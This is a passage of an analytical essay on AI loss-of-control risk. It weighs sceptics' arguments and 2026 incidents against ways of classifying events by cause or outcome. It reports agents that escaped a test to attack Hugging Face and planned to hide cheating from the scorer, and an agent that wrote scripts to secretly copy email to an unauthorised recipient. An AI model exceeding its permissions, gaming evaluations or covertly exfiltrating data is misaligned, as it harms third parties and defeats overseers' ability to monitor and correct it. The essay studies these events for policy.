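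These are good objections to experiments such as those that told models to pursue a goal "at all costs". Without a comparison with gentler instructions, the results may mostly reflect the prompt.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that catastrophic misalignment is a very speculative risk. In their view, a company wouldn't trust an AI system with important decisions until it had performed reliably in less important ones, and a system that pursued its instructions in absurd ways would fail long before it earned that trust. They preferred familiar methods of control, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shutdowns.

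Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that developers could prevent most misuse by changing the model, because a model often lacks the information to distinguish requests with a harmful purpose from others. They wanted the main defences to be outside the model. The hospital, for example, would secure its server properly, which would help whether a criminal or the agent itself had started the break-in. This approach makes the distinction between the two risks less important for the victim, but not for the developer.

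Narayanan was a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, and Kapoor belonged to its writing group. The report records that some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction, while others expect that systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The incidents have answered part of the sceptics' case. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, although nobody had told them to do so or to achieve their goal at all costs. Investigators examined many transcripts instead of relying on one memorable conversation. The AI Security Institute has since compared several models on the same task and varied the instructions, which partly meets its own researchers' standards.

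The incidents also exposed a weakness in the argument that companies will test a system before trusting it. OpenAI's agents caused harm during a test, before the company had put them in charge of anything important. Testing is a sensible way to build trust, but it offers less protection if a model can attack other organisations during the tests.

The incidents don't show scheming in its strongest sense, where a model hides a lasting aim of its own, for example by pretending to be loyal for months while waiting for a chance to escape. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they often wrote down their plans where OpenAI could have read them. They did plan to hide their cheating from the scorer, which is worrying.

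Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* goes further and argues that the agents had no real agency. Its author defines agency as the ability to originate one's own goals, and thinks the agents broke out only to serve the goal they were given. The UN panel's brief says that in the same events the agents pursued a goal that the developers had not assigned. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI assigned the test but not the cheating.

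Policymakers can use the category without settling this disagreement. The economist's agent crossed a limit that nobody had told it to cross, whether or not it had a goal of its own. The article is also right that people should remain responsible, but policymakers can hold them responsible without claiming that someone ordered the break-in.

The incidents also strengthen the case for Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedies. Fewer permissions, stronger isolation and a monitor whose output somebody read would all have helped at OpenAI. It is less clear that they will be enough for more capable agents. The UN panel says that stopping these agents doesn't prove people could stop stronger ones, but it doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it might happen. The incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their limits, but much weaker evidence about whether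 people could permanently lose control.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposed five warning levels above normal operation, but the Hugging Face case shows how hard it is to place an event on such a scale. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes measurable harm, strategic concealment, and several warning signs in one case. The intrusion began in a test, as in Level 1, but it harmed a working company and had most of the features of Level 4. The scale doesn't seem to account for tests that have effects outside the test environment.

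### Whether the category distracts from present harms

Another objection to treating loss of control separately is that it takes attention and money from harms that people already suffer. The Safety Report gives this objection some support. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The narrower scope was meant to complement other assessments, including the UN panel's, and did not imply that the omitted harms had stopped mattering.

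The loss-of-control category probably didn't cause this change. The narrower report still covers fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, under malicious use. A government that cares mainly about present harms could keep the distinction between misuse and evasion and spend most of its money on misuse. Unauthorised actions by agents are also a present harm for Hugging Face and Services Australia.

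The sceptics still have a strong point about proportion, because fraud with AI-generated content may affect far more people than escaped agents do. The Safety Report says that such crimes are well documented but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited. A government can't divide its budget sensibly between the two risks by comparing a few dramatic incidents with a large but poorly measured problem.

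### Sorting by outcome

A government could avoid arguments about causes by sorting events according to the damage they do. It would treat the two hospital break-ins the same, because both exposed the same records and stopped the same bookings for two days. The various classifications give quite different results:

| Basis for sorting | The ordered break-in | The unasked break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the harm | Misuse | Evasion of oversight |
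| The Safety Report's categories | Malicious use | Malfunction |
| Apollo's degrees of loss of control | Not clearly on the scale, because the agent followed its user's orders | Deviation |
| Which of the company's controls failed | Probably refusals and checks on users | Access limits and monitoring |
| Outcome | Copied records and two days without bookings | Copied records and two days without bookings |

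Suppose an AI takes down a hospital's booking system. Sorting by outcome is fair to the patients, who need the same help whether the AI evaded oversight or someone misused it. It is also quicker, because the hospital knows the system is down long before it knows why. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and only later as the result of misalignment. The damage to Hugging Face was the same under both explanations, so a reporting deadline based on damage, like those in the European code, wouldn't have needed to change.

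Outcomes can be hard to classify, though. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists the intrusion as disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but many people would hesitate to class it with a power station. An AI system wrote the explanation, and the OECD cautions that the monitor's contents aren't its official view, but a human analyst would also have to decide whether Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure.

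The bigger disadvantage is that the outcome alone doesn't help anyone prevent the next case. A health ministry that records only two two-day outages can't tell whether the developer should check its customers more carefully or train its agent to respect limits. The risk of a repeat may also differ. The police can arrest the criminal, although others may copy his method. The economist's agent may be running in thousands of other companies, with the same tendency to break into a server whenever a table is incomplete.

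It therefore makes sense to use an event's outcome for urgent decisions, such as how quickly to report it and how much help to send. The cause should determine what the developer has to fix. The amount of damage matters for compensation whether risks are sorted by outcome or by cause, but a court will also need to know who could have prevented the damage.

Sorting only by outcome would also miss events that do no damage. On 18 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so no one was harmed, and a company that tracked only damage would have had no reason to investigate. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist prompt injection. If so, a safeguard against attacks by people made the model less trustworthy.
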